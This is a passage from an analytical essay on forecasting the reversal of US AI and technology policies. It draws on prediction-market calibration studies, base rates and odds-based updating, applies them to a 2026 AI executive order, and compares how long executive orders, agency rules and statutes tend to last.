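Much larger data sets exist for elections. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared daily forecasts of the 2024 presidential race using trading data that Kalshi supplied. Four large markets, including Kalshi, scored between 0.166 and 0.185 (lower is better), and three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219. In all seven battleground states, Kalshi also beat the poll-based models that published state forecasts.

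The national comparison covers only one election, and a Harris win would have reversed the ranking, because the markets leaned towards Trump and the models did not. A score of 0.166 corresponds to a steady forecast of about 59% for Trump, and 0.25 to a forecast of 50%. The results from small markets are more useful for policy questions. Six days before the election, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House districts, which attracted less than $250,000 in total. On those races FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192, while Kalshi scored 0.241, barely better than forecasting 50% every time. The market on Biden's AI order attracted roughly four times as much money as the average House contract, while Kalshi's market on the presidential winner attracted more than $250 million.

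Crane and Strumpf also found that 86% of election traders on Kalshi were men and half were under 30. People with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and their positions were unrelated to the politics of their home areas. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Harris. In a busy market, frequent traders set the price and cancel out wishful betting, but a market with six or 18 participants may have no such traders.

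Fan and colleagues studied something more like a policy reversal: geopolitical events, such as military strikes, that either happen by a deadline or don't. Polymarket had reported that its prices were 90.4% accurate a month before resolution, counting a price as accurate if it was on the right side of 50 cents. Since 74% of markets resolve No, most of that accuracy comes from low prices on events that didn't happen. The researchers therefore looked only at events that did happen. One day before the first news report, 56% of 208 unscheduled geopolitical events were priced at 50 cents or more, compared with all 51 of the interest-rate decisions they checked.

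Market prices predicted whether an event would happen much better than when it would happen. Only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing. A week before the American strike on Iran on February 28, 2026, traders priced a strike by the end of the year at 75 cents and one by February 28 at 20 cents. Executive orders fall somewhere between strikes and rate decisions in how predictable their timing is. The date of a revocation planned for a president's first day in office is known in advance, but Trump cancelled the signing ceremony for the AI order of June 2026 on the day it was scheduled.

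Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured calibration across 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. His method fits this equation to prices and outcomes:

logit(P) = a + b × logit(p)

Here p is the market price, P is how often events at that price happened, and logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). If a is near zero and b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%. For political contracts on Kalshi, b was above 1 at nearly every time horizon and reached 1.83 between two days and a month before resolution. At that value, a contract trading at 70 cents wins about 83% of the time.

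Political contracts had the best Brier score of Le's six categories, 0.119, but by far the worst calibration. Their prices were good at separating what would happen from what would not, but they were too close to 50%. A reader can partly correct for this. With Le's b of 1.73 for contracts more than a month from resolution, the 15% forecast about the reporting duty becomes about 5%, the same as the figure from the 43 forecasters. The same correction raises the 66% forecast for the Diffusion Rule to 76%, which is further from what happened. The correction helps only on average, and only if other platforms err in the same way as Kalshi. Even on Kalshi, contracts about the Trump administration's actions ranged from overconfident (b = 0.54) to underconfident (b = 1.64).

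### Thin trading, distant deadlines and disputed wording

A price in a thin market may reflect a single trade. Traders had put about $62,000 into the Polymarket contract on AI review by the morning of June 4, but about $61,000 of that had arrived in the previous 24 hours. Only about $1,000 had therefore changed hands when the price was 94 cents on June 2. A tracker also recorded swings of about 50 cents within an hour on May 31, two days before Trump signed anything.

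More trading doesn't always make prices more accurate. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) sorted political contracts on Polymarket into four groups by how much people had already traded them. Buyers of longshots, the cheap contracts on unlikely events, lost money in all four groups, with losses of about 4% in the least traded group and about 29% in the most traded. A price of a few cents on an unlikely repeal is probably too high, even in a heavily traded market.

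Distant deadlines push prices in the same direction. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) explains that a bet ties up money that could be earning a return elsewhere. At a price of 20 cents, betting on the event takes 20 cents and betting against it takes 80, so traders who doubt the event give up more return while they wait. Many of them stay out, and the price drifts up towards 50 cents. If a repeal two years away trades at 5 cents, betting against it earns 5 cents on a stake of 95, or about 2.6% a year, which is hardly worthwhile even for someone who is sure. Metaculus forecasts don't tie up any money, so this should distort them less.

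On Polymarket, anyone can dispute the proposed outcome of a question, and if the dispute continues, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on it. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes against about 159,000 proposed outcomes, or 1%. He also found 1,549 official clarifications of the rules. Most of the clarifications he could match to a question's settlement process came after that process had formally begun but before anyone had proposed an outcome, so people may have bought contracts before the terms were final.

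A dispute in June 2026 over whether a memorandum between the United States and Iran was a "permanent" peace deal involved more than $120 million in bets, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). Critics called the memorandum an interim measure, while 99% of the voting power backed Yes. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that the people ruling on contested bets had often placed bets in the same markets.

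The 1% average almost certainly understates the risk for policy questions, because most markets concern things like match results and crypto prices, which are much easier to settle than whether an agency has shut down. Even simple questions can differ between platforms. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) notes that Kalshi takes New York City's highest temperature from Central Park, while Polymarket takes it from LaGuardia Airport. The 2026 questions about government checks on AI models differed more. A voluntary scheme might have met Polymarket's criteria but could never have met Metaculus's, so the gap between their prices doesn't show which crowd was better informed.

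## Building a forecast from the base rate

Prediction markets and forecasting sites have covered only a handful of technology policies, and some of those prices came from a few traders. For most policies, forecasters have to estimate the probability of reversal themselves. One way is to start from how often presidents have reversed similar policies, adjust that rate for what is unusual about the case, and estimate how much of the risk falls before the forecast's deadline.

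### Choosing the starting rate

The reference class should match the policy's legal form and whether the White House changes party, because a forecaster can usually identify the form immediately and estimate the probability that the party changes. The rates below come from the counts in earlier sections. The last column matters as much as the rate, because a question with a one-year deadline needs a different probability from one that covers a full term.

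| Policy | Starting rate after a change of party | When most of the risk falls |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 13% to 15% over the next term (orders from 1937 to 2021); 4%, 17% to 28%, and 64% in the first year after the last three changes | First day to first year |
| Economically significant agency rule from the old president's last year | At most 10% delayed or cancelled in the first year (2017) | Delays in the first weeks, repeals two to four years in |
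| Significant late rule, cancelled by Congress | At most 6% (2017), 2% (2021) and 6% (2025) | First five months |
| Well-known technology policy the parties have fought over | 60% in the first year (6 of 10) | First year |

There is no usable count of how often guidance or statutes are reversed. Guidance is probably at least as likely to be reversed as an executive order. A reasonable forecast for repeal of a statute within a year is a few percent at most, unless one party holds the White House and both chambers of Congress and has the votes for repeal.

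These rates already include the effect of a change of party, so a forecaster who starts from one of them should not raise it because the new president is from the other party. The rate in the last row also includes the effect of controversy, so it should not be raised for that either.

### Adjusting for the case

The adjustment is easier with odds than with percentages. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 14% chance is 0.14/0.86, or odds of 0.163. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, then says:

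new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this evidence if the reversal is coming ÷ chance of seeing it if it isn't)

The part in brackets is a multiplier. If candidates attack 40% of the orders they later revoke and only 2% of the orders they later keep, an attack multiplies the odds of revocation by 20. Evidence that is equally common in both groups has a multiplier of 1, so it doesn't change the odds, however striking it looks. The probability of revocation is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

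The multiplier for hard-to-undo outcomes can come from data. Lowande and Poznansky found lifetime revocation rates of 21% for orders with such outcomes, 30% for other orders and 26% overall. Compared with the average order, the odds of revocation are therefore multiplied by about 0.76 if the outcome is hard to undo and by about 1.2 if it isn't, both small adjustments. An order that only sets up a commission or calls for recommendations doesn't count as hard to undo. Hard-to-undo outcomes protect a policy's effects more than its text. Biden paused construction of Trump's border wall in 2021, but miles of barrier are still standing, and stopping work meant cancelling contracts and changing the government's position in many land cases.

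Organised beneficiaries are people or companies who gain from a policy and will fight to keep it. Political scientists call this policy feedback, and the usual example is Social Security, whose tens of millions of recipients make cuts politically dangerous. Lowande and Poznansky treat it as separate from hard-to-undo outcomes, although one policy can have both. For example, an order that opens federal waters to oil drilling leads to extraction that can't be undone and gives energy companies an investment to defend. It may also annoy beachfront property owners, so feedback can raise the risk of reversal as well as lower it. Beneficiaries probably helped preserve Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, Obama's program protecting people brought to the country illegally as children, which Trump tried and failed to end. No one has measured a multiplier for this kind of evidence, so a forecaster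 has to guess one. A guess between 0.5 and 1 seems reasonable for most policies with active defenders.

The adjustment for cross-party support also has to be a guess. Biden kept both of Trump's AI orders, and the CHIPS Act survived Trump's calls to scrap it, but such cases are too few to justify anything more precise than halving the odds of reversal.

### Order 14110 as it looked in November 2024

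Biden's main AI order is a good test because the best evidence was public well before the order was revoked. According to Improve the News, Trump said in December 2023 that he would cancel it "on day one", and the Republican platform repeated the pledge in July 2024. By the second week of November 2024 Trump had won, so forecasters no longer had to account for the chance that he would lose.

The starting rate was about 14%, the middle of the range for an order's first change of party. Two pieces of evidence then roughly cancel. The order mostly gave agencies tasks, which Lowande and Poznansky would not classify as a hard-to-undo outcome, so its odds go up slightly. Biden signed it while Republicans held the House, and presidents have been slightly less likely to revoke orders that date from divided government, so its odds go down by about as much. That leaves the promise to do nearly all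 the work:

| Multiplier for the promise | New odds | Chance of revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 45% |
| 20 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 50 | 8.1 | 89% |

Each multiplier implies how often presidents keep promises to cancel a named order. A multiplier of 20, for example, implies that they keep 77% of them. Research on how often presidents keep their promises can therefore narrow the choice of multiplier.

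The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated nearly half of Obama's campaign promises as kept, and about a quarter of Trump's from 2016. Starting from a 14% probability, reaching those rates means multiplying the odds by about 5 and 2. Political scientists who compare party pledges with later government action usually find that governments at least partly fulfil more than half, which would put the multiplier above 6.

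All of these figures are probably too low for a promise to revoke an order. They include promises that needed votes in Congress, such as Trump's to repeal the Affordable Care Act, whereas a president can revoke an order alone. The Mexico City policy on foreign aid and abortion is a closer comparison, since a new president could also reverse it alone and did so at all five changes of party from 1993 to 2021. Five cases are too few to justify certainty, so a common rule for short records adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. That gives six out of seven, or 86%, and a multiplier of about 37. But the policy is famous because presidents keep reversing it, so 37 is probably too high.

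The wording of a promise matters too. Trump's 2016 promise to cancel Obama's unconstitutional actions named no order and left him to decide which ones qualified, and it led to only 11 revocations in his first year. The 2023 promise named a single order and a date. For that promise, a multiplier of about 20 seems defensible, which gives a forecast of 77%. Reasonable outer limits of 10 and 40 give a range of 62% to 87%.

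The Metaculus crowd was at 89%, higher than the 77% this method gives. Trump did revoke the order, so the crowd scored better, with a Brier score of 0.01 against 0.05 for this method and 0.74 for a forecaster who stopped at the 14% base rate. One question can't show that the crowd's method was better, but it does show how much worse a forecaster can score by using only the base rate and ignoring a direct promise.

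A forecaster in November 2024 could not have started from the 64% of Biden's orders that Trump revoked in his first year, because nobody knew that rate yet. From 64%, multiplying the odds by 5 to account for a campaign promise would be enough to reach 90%, but it would count the promise twice, because the revoked orders include many that Trump had campaigned against.

### Spreading the chance over time

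If the risk is the same every year, a 14% chance over a four-year term means a 3.7% chance each year, because 1 − (1 − 0.037)⁴ ≈ 0.14. This is slightly more than the 3.5% you get by dividing by four, and it puts about a quarter of the risk in the first year. Revocations of executive orders come much earlier. Biden revoked at least 37 of Trump's orders in 2021 and about five more in the following three years, so roughly nine in ten came in the first year. On that pattern, 12.6 percentage points of the 14% fall in year one and 1.4 in the remaining three years.

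Applying the same pattern to Order 14110 turns a 77% chance of reversal over the term into a 69% chance by January 2026. The remaining 7.7 points cover the last three years of the term. The order has a 31% chance of surviving the first year, so if it does survive, its chance of being reversed later is about 25%. Forecasters often make the avoidable mistake of not lowering their probability as the months pass. The probability should drop faster if the president promised to act "on day one," because letting that day pass already breaks part of the promise.

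Other instruments need a different curve. An agency that has to go through public comment will rarely finish repealing a major rule in a president's first year, so the forecast for a first-year repeal should be close to zero even when the forecast for the term is high. Nearly all the risk that Congress will cancel a late rule ends when the fast procedure expires in spring. The remaining risk comes from the agency and the courts.

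### The June 2026 AI order, to the end of 2029

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up voluntary government testing of the most capable AI models. Whether a president will formally revoke it by December 31, 2029 is still an open question. This could happen in three ways: Trump revokes it before he leaves office on January 20, 2029, a Democratic successor revokes it in the eleven months after that, or a Republican successor does.

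#### The election

Betting markets on which party will win the 2028 presidential election have been fairly steady. They gave the Democrats a 60% chance in mid-April (Draeger, *Democrats Gain Early Betting Market Edge for 2028*, 2026) and 61% two days later (IBTimes UK, *Democrats Surge to 61% Chance of Winning 2028 Election*, 2026). On June 18, Polymarket's price for the Democrats was 58.5%, with $1.86 million traded in total (CryptoSlate, *Which party wins 2028 US Presidential Election?*, 2026).

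Those prices predate the midterms. *Dem Star Vaults Past Republicans in 2028 Odds After Midterm Bloodbath* (Ornedo, 2026) reported the day after the vote that Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia had risen eight points on Kalshi to 20%, ahead of Vice President JD Vance at 16%. This is weak evidence about which party will win, because some of Ossoff's gain may have come from other Democrats. Rasmussen Reports' *Most Expect Democrats to Win White House in 2028*, a poll of 938 likely voters in late November, found that 52% expected a Democratic win and 29% a Republican one, but these shares of voters are not probabilities of winning.

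Le's correction for political contracts on Kalshi would raise the 60% to 67%, and the midterms and the poll also support a higher figure, so a forecaster who used them would end up somewhere in the 60s. The calculation below keeps 60% because the difference has very little effect on the result.

#### What a Democratic president would do

The deadline falls before the end of the new president's first year, so the forecast starts from a first-year reversal rate. After the last three changes of party, that rate was 4%, about 22%, and 64%, for an average of about 30%. Weighting the three equally is a compromise between treating 2025 as an exception and treating it as typical of future transitions.

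The evidence in this case is mixed. No Democrat has formally entered the race, so no candidate has made a promise about the order. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the order's structure as close to the Biden-era requirement that Trump revoked. Biden's version was mandatory, but a Democrat would have little reason to object to government testing as such, which is a reason to halve the odds of reversal.

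A Democratic president might instead consider the order too weak. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes the order's statement that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. A president who wanted compulsory testing could leave the order in place and use another legal authority, but might find it tidier to write a new order and revoke this one, as Clinton did with Reagan's order on regulatory review. This possibility is a reason to multiply the odds by perhaps 1.5.

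Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's client alert, says the order "builds significant institutional architecture", including classified tests run by the National Security Agency. The agency could keep running its tests after a revocation, so this protects the testing more than the order's text, and the forecast includes no adjustment for it. The two multipliers combine to 0.75, which, applied to the odds, lowers the forecast from 30% to about 24%, rounded here to 25%.

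#### Revocation without a change of party

Trump cancelled five of his 220 first-term orders, about 2%, before leaving office. Those orders had been in force for around two years on average, about as long as this one has until January 2029. But his second administration has already changed course on AI at least three times, so 2% looks too low. Multiplying the odds by 5 gives about 10%.

There is no recent precedent for a Republican successor. Lowande and Poznansky's figures imply that presidents revoke about one order in ten in the term after a same-party handover. This forecast covers less than a full term, so a 5% chance of revocation by the end of 2029 seems about right.

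#### The result

With T for the chance that Trump revokes the order first, C for a change of party, and D and R for revocation by a Democratic or Republican successor:

P = T + (1 − T) × [C × D + (1 − C) × R]

P = 0.10 + 0.90 × [0.60 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.05] = 0.253

So the forecast is about 25%. More than half of it, 13.5 points, comes from a Democratic successor, 10 points from Trump and barely 2 from a Republican successor. Changing one input at a time shows which of them deserves the work:

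| Input | Value used | Range tried | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump revokes it before leaving office | 10% | 2% to 20% | 19% to 34% |
| A Democrat wins in 2028 | 60% | 50% to 70% | 24% to 27% |
| A Democratic president revokes it in 2029 | 25% | 4% to 64% | 14% to 46% |
| A Republican successor revokes it in 2029 | 5% | 2% to 10% | 24% to 27% |

Different assumptions about what the next Democratic president would do change the forecast by 32 points, while different election odds change it by about three. Even knowing the winner would only put the forecast at 14.5% for a Republican or 32.5% for a Democrat. A forecaster with limited time should spend it on what Democrats are saying about the order and whether mass revocations like Biden's and Trump's have become standard practice, and almost none of it on the 2028 election markets.

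The most informative event would be a pledge in the 2028 Democratic platform to revoke this order by name. That would raise D to about 77%, the figure for Order 14110, and the overall forecast to about 53%.

The forecast also depends on the wording of the question. Presidents have often amended security-related orders instead of revoking them, as three did with Obama's 2015 order on cyberattack sanctions. If the question also counted amendments, the forecast would need to be much higher than 25%. Whether developers were still submitting models for testing would need a separate forecast, because a president could let the scheme lapse without amending or revoking the order.

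### Evidence that base rates help

The best-known evidence for starting from base rates comes from forecasting tournaments that the research arm of the US intelligence agencies ran from 2011 to 2015. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists who led the winning team, gave randomly chosen volunteers about an hour of training, which included looking for comparable past cases before considering the details of a question. The trained volunteers' Brier scores were roughly 6% to 11% better than those of untrained ones. The training also taught other habits, so the improvement can't be attributed to base rates alone.

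Tetlock and Mellers later helped run a more direct test on AI models. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gave four models 100 questions and tested 37 additions to a plain request for a probability. Asking the model how often similar events had happened and telling it to adjust from there improved the Brier score by 0.011, about 5% of the models' average score. A prompt to reason in frequencies improved it by 0.014. Neither gain was statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tried.

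Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning made them clearly worse, by 0.030. It also produced the boldest forecasts of any prompt, averaging 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request. Those models are two years old and were weak forecasters, so the result may not apply to current models or to people. It is still a reason for caution with the method in this section, because multipliers make it easy to become confident too quickly. Three multipliers of 3 raise a 14% chance to 81%, and if all three come from one fact, such as a party's dislike of a policy, the forecaster has counted that fact three times.

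Newer systems build the same procedure into the software. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) has a model set a base probability and then update it factor by factor, and reports consistent gains on live forecasting questions with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The base probability is the model's own estimate, not a count of past cases, so the gain may come from separating the steps. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training environment for forecasting agents, tells them to anchor on the record of similar cases (the outside view) so that a "vivid but unrepresentative story" doesn't dominate.

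How much case details improve on the base rate depends on the question. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents forecast the results of small research experiments that they had designed and registered in advance. The base rate alone scored 0.240 (lower is better), barely better than a coin toss. The agents scored 0.192, and the average forecast of six AI judges, who saw only the registrations and the paper behind the experiments, scored 0.179. Case details helped a lot, but the agents' additional reading and searching brought no measurable gain over what an outside reader could see. Scientific experiments differ greatly from executive orders, but a similar pattern would explain why a promise in a party platform was more useful for forecasting in 2024 than most of the commentary about it.

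### When behavior changes

The serious objection to forecasting from a base rate is that it assumes presidents will keep behaving as they have. Suppose that at each change of party, a forecaster had estimated the chance that the new president would revoke each of the old president's orders in the first year, using the average first-year revocation rate from earlier changes since 2001.

| New president | Forecast for each order | Share revoked in first year | Brier score |
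|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama, 2009 | 7% | 3% | 0.03 |
| Donald Trump, 2017 | 5% | 4% | 0.04 |
| Joe Biden, 2021 | 5% | 17% to 28% | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Donald Trump, 2025 | 9% | 64% | 0.53 |

The base rate was excellent twice, mediocre or worse in 2021, and in 2025 more than twice as bad as a coin toss.

A forecaster who starts from a base rate can adjust it for evidence, and in late 2024 there was plenty, including the jump under Biden in 2021 and a campaign run partly against Biden's orders. But few people would have raised their forecast from 9% to 64% because of it. That requires multiplying the odds by 18, which would have been a bold choice for the average order, since no candidate had ever mentioned most of the orders.

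Giving more weight to recent cases helps only if the recent change in the reversal rate lasts. Until another change of party shows whether it does, the starting rate for an ordinary executive order in a new president's first year should be an average over both possibilities, and the 30% used above will probably turn out to be far too high or far too low.

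## What the numbers mean for planning AI policy

People planning AI policy have to weigh how soon each instrument takes effect against how long it is likely to last. An executive order takes effect soonest, and a statute usually lasts longest.

### An order, a rule and a statute compared

Historical averages are a poor guide to how long a contested policy lasts. At Thrower's cancellation rate of 1.1% a year, the average executive order would last about 90 years (1 ÷ 0.011), but her data include many orders that no later president had reason to cancel. A contested AI policy faces most of its risk of being canceled when a president of the other party takes office.

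Suppose the Trump administration starts work on such a policy in January 2027. It can sign an order, have an agency write a rule, or negotiate a statute with the new Democratic Congress. The expected number of years in force up to January 2033 is then:

expected years = a + 4 − c × r × (4 − d)

Here a is the number of years the policy is in force before the January 2029 inauguration (negative if it starts later), c is the chance of a change of party, r is the chance that the new administration then cancels the policy, and d is how many years into the term the cancellation takes effect. The formula leaves out the chance that Trump reverses the policy himself.

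Betting markets imply that c, the chance that the White House changes party, is about 60%. That is also reasonable for 2032, since the White House changed party after six of the nine elections from 1992 to 2024. For a contested order or rule, r, the chance that the new administration reverses it, is 60%, the first-year rate for well-known technology policies. The estimates assume that the order takes effect at once and that a hostile successor cancels it on the first day. They assume that the rule takes 18 months to write and 30 months to repeal, about as long as Trump's EPA took to repeal the Clean Power Plan. For the statute, r is 10%, which is a guess, and repeal comes after a year. Congress is assumed to pass the statute at the end of 2027, and it takes effect 18 months later.

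The last column extends the calculation to January 2037. A second threat arises only if a Republican wins in 2028 and a Democrat wins in 2032, which has a 24% chance.

| Instrument | Starts | Chance that a hostile successor cancels it | Expected years to January 2033 (of 6) | Expected years to January 2037 (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested executive order | January 2027 | 60% | 4.6 | 6.5 |
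| Contested agency rule | Mid-2028 | 60% | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Statute | Mid-2029 | 10% | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Order with average opposition | January 2027 | 30% | 5.3 | 8.3 |

The statute's expected years in force exceed the contested order's only from around the end of 2035, because the statute starts two and a half years later. This comparison assumes that Congress passes the statute. If the bill has a one-in-three chance of passing, its expected years in force to 2037 fall from 7.0 to 2.3. But a president can sign an order now and replace it with a statute later if Congress passes one, so that the policy starts early and is more likely to last.

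However, presidents can issue executive orders only under powers they already have. Biden needed the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report to the government. A policy that imposes new duties on companies may need a statute from the start.

Reducing the opposition to an order keeps it in force longer than turning it into a statute does. In the table, halving the chance of cancellation adds 1.7 years by 2037, while the statute adds half a year. The estimate is rough because first-year revocation rates have varied widely since 2017.

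The rule does about as well as the order because repealing a rule is slow, but the rule loses that advantage if the new administration stops enforcing it. If enforcement ended after four months, as with the AI Diffusion Rule, the rule's expected years in effect to 2033 would drop from 4.0 to 3.2.

### What has made policies last

Congress can write an executive order's requirement into law. In 2022 it did this with the requirement in Trump's 2020 order that agencies list their AI uses. Agencies kept those lists under Biden and then under Trump again.

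A statute can also forbid an agency to loosen its own standards, as the law on appliance efficiency does. Revesz describes a similar clause in the Safe Drinking Water Act. Agencies may still look for ways around such clauses, as the Energy Department did in 2020 when it created new product classes for fast dishwashers and laundry machines. The Biden administration withdrew those classes after litigation. Congress can also still cancel a standard. In an AI law, a clause like this would keep a later administration from weakening safety tests, but it could also keep officials from dropping a test that no longer measured anything useful.

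Money already spent probably helped protect the CHIPS Act, but AI safety policy creates few such investments. The closest equivalents are the testing agreements between the government and AI developers, which survived the revocation of Executive Order 14110.

Those agreements also show that an institution can last when both parties find it useful. Before the 2024 election, supporters of the AI Safety Institute feared that Trump would close it. Clifford Chance's *AI Pulse Check*, a client briefing from November 2024, reports that more than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to establish the institute in law. It outlasted the order without that legislation, but it might not have if its focus had not shifted to national security.

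A new president cannot repeal state laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. States can repeal their own laws, as Colorado did with its ban on algorithmic discrimination. But to remove the requirements on advanced models everywhere, opponents would have to persuade three legislatures or get Congress to override the state laws.

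### Drafting a rule to survive a partial defeat

Courts end some policies before a new president can. An agency can limit the damage by making a rule severable, meaning that the rest can stand if a court strikes down one part. Under a test dating to a 1988 Supreme Court case, judges ask whether the agency intended the rest to survive and whether it could still work without the missing part.

Revesz counted the proposed and final rules that mention severability. From 2001 to 2022 there were about 26 a year on average, with a high of 63 in 2020. The number rose to 147 in 2023 and 327 in 2024, even though agencies published unusually few rules in those years. The 2024 figure is about 6% of that year's 5,137 rules.

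The increase followed signs that the Supreme Court was becoming harder on agencies. In the six months before the court agreed to hear *Loper Bright*, the case that ended deference to agencies, 40 rules mentioned severability, compared with 84 in the six months afterwards. Revesz considers the timing suggestive but not proof that the court's shift caused the increase.

He recommends that agencies state in both the proposed and the final rule that the parts can stand alone, invite comments on the point, and put the statement in the binding text as well as the introduction. Agencies should also explain how each part would work alone. The Labor Department did this in a 2024 rule on temporary farm workers. One commenter argued that the parts couldn't be separated because they all served the same goal. The department replied that protecting workers from retaliation and telling recruits about job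 conditions each served that goal independently. An agency could make the same argument for an AI rule that required both safety tests and incident reports.

Severability can save part of a rule when a court strikes down the rest. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit struck down the blocking and discrimination bans in the FCC's earlier net neutrality rules but left the disclosure requirement for internet providers, which is still in force. The FCC's rule hadn't mentioned severability, but the court accepted the agency lawyer's explanation at oral argument that the requirement could stand without the bans.

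Stating that a rule's parts are separable doesn't always save the rest of the rule when a court strikes down one part. In 2022 the same court threw out a Securities and Exchange Commission plan that included such a statement, because removing the unlawful part would have left the plan requiring both a two-thirds vote and a simple majority for the same decisions. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), lower courts had blocked an air pollution plan in 12 of the 23 states it covered. The Supreme Court sided with the remaining 11, finding that the EPA hadn't explained whether the plan would still be cost-effective with fewer states.

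Revesz counted what agencies wrote, not how many rules survived in court as a result. Severability also does not stop Congress from cancelling a whole rule under the Congressional Review Act, or an agency from repealing its own rule.

Revesz also advises agencies to cite earlier rules that used the same power. Courts are more suspicious when an agency claims a new power under an old statute, and they give more weight to an interpretation that the agency adopted soon after Congress passed the law and has kept since. Most AI regulation can't meet that standard because the statutes are older than the technology. New legislation is therefore more valuable for AI than for areas such as air pollution.

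### What companies did when requirements ended

In its November 2024 briefing, Clifford Chance advised companies to keep managing AI risks whatever happened to Biden's order. The firm reasoned that the companies' methods mostly followed generally accepted practice and would probably outlast the order.

The clearest evidence of what companies did is that OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the renamed institute on testing after Trump revoked the order. Three more developers had signed agreements by June 2026, but the agreements did not replace the reports that the Biden administration had proposed to require. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggests that developers take part in voluntary testing partly to head off stricter rules. If he is right, voluntary testing might shrink if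 the threat of regulation did.

The unenforced Diffusion Rule left chip exporters unsure which older duties still applied, so they could not treat a withdrawn requirement as gone. New federal demands can also arrive suddenly, as Anthropic found in June 2026. By early December, a White House body called the SI Force had given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

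A company can decide whether to keep a compliance program that is no longer required by comparing the cost of keeping it with the expected cost of rebuilding it. If a testing team costs $1 million a year and rebuilding it would cost $10 million, keeping it for four years is worthwhile if the requirement has more than a 40% chance of returning in that time. These figures are illustrative, and no good base rate exists for how often requirements return. Where a state law already imposes the same requirement, the company needs the program anyway.

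### The case for policies that are easy to change

People who vote for a candidate because she promises to end a policy can reasonably expect it to end. Their votes count for less when an outgoing administration rushes to finish rules before a deadline so that the next Congress can't easily cancel them, as Biden's did in spring 2024. This is a weaker objection to statutes, which need approval from both chambers and usually the president, and which a later Congress can repeal. It applies to both parties, since the second Trump administration has also sought repeals that its successors could not undo.

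AI also changes quickly. Vinh Nguyen, Ferren's co-author, writes that the most advanced systems improve over months, and that evaluators who can't keep up will test "yesterday's models against yesterday's threats". Biden's 2023 order identified the most powerful models by how much computing went into training them, while the June 2026 order uses a classified test of hacking ability. A permanent law requiring the first method would have been hard to adjust.

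A durable law can also be too weak. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) says the bill would arguably make it harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that passing it could forestall stronger rules. People who want strict regulation should therefore be wary of a statute that is only better than nothing, since a Congress that has just passed one may not return to the subject for years.

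Lawmakers can plan for reversals by giving laws expiry dates. A House draft from June 2026 would have overridden some state AI laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress would then have had to renew the override or let the states' powers return.

A policy with an expiry date can still last a long time. The national emergency behind Obama's 2015 sanctions on cyberattackers lapses unless the president renews it each year, yet three presidents have kept it going for more than eleven years. Renewal is easy because a president can do it alone, while Congress is slower. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). An AI safety law that needed a new vote every three years could expire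 because Congress didn't get to it in time.

A sensible compromise is to put the basic duties and powers in a statute and let an agency revise the technical details on a fixed schedule. But a later administration could use that flexibility to set tests that every model passes. Requiring the agency to publish its tests and its reasons for changing them would make this visible, though it would not prevent it.

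### The midterms and the bills before Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. The Associated Press reported that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts had changed hands (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Trump promised both to use his veto and to work with Democrats, according to PBS (Landers, 2026, *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress*).

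Democrats can't pass AI legislation alone. Republicans held 53 Senate seats before the election, so if Democrats gained seven seats and lost none, they would have 54. That is six short of the 60 votes most bills need and 13 short of overriding a veto. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described Trump as opposed to regulation.

By early December members had put forward three serious bills on the most advanced AI models. Hashim and his co-authors report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

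| Bill | Sponsors | Main feature | How a later administration could weaken it without Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent verification, with no binding federal safety standards | Decline to use the power to block models |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Government approval before a model's release | Approve almost everything |
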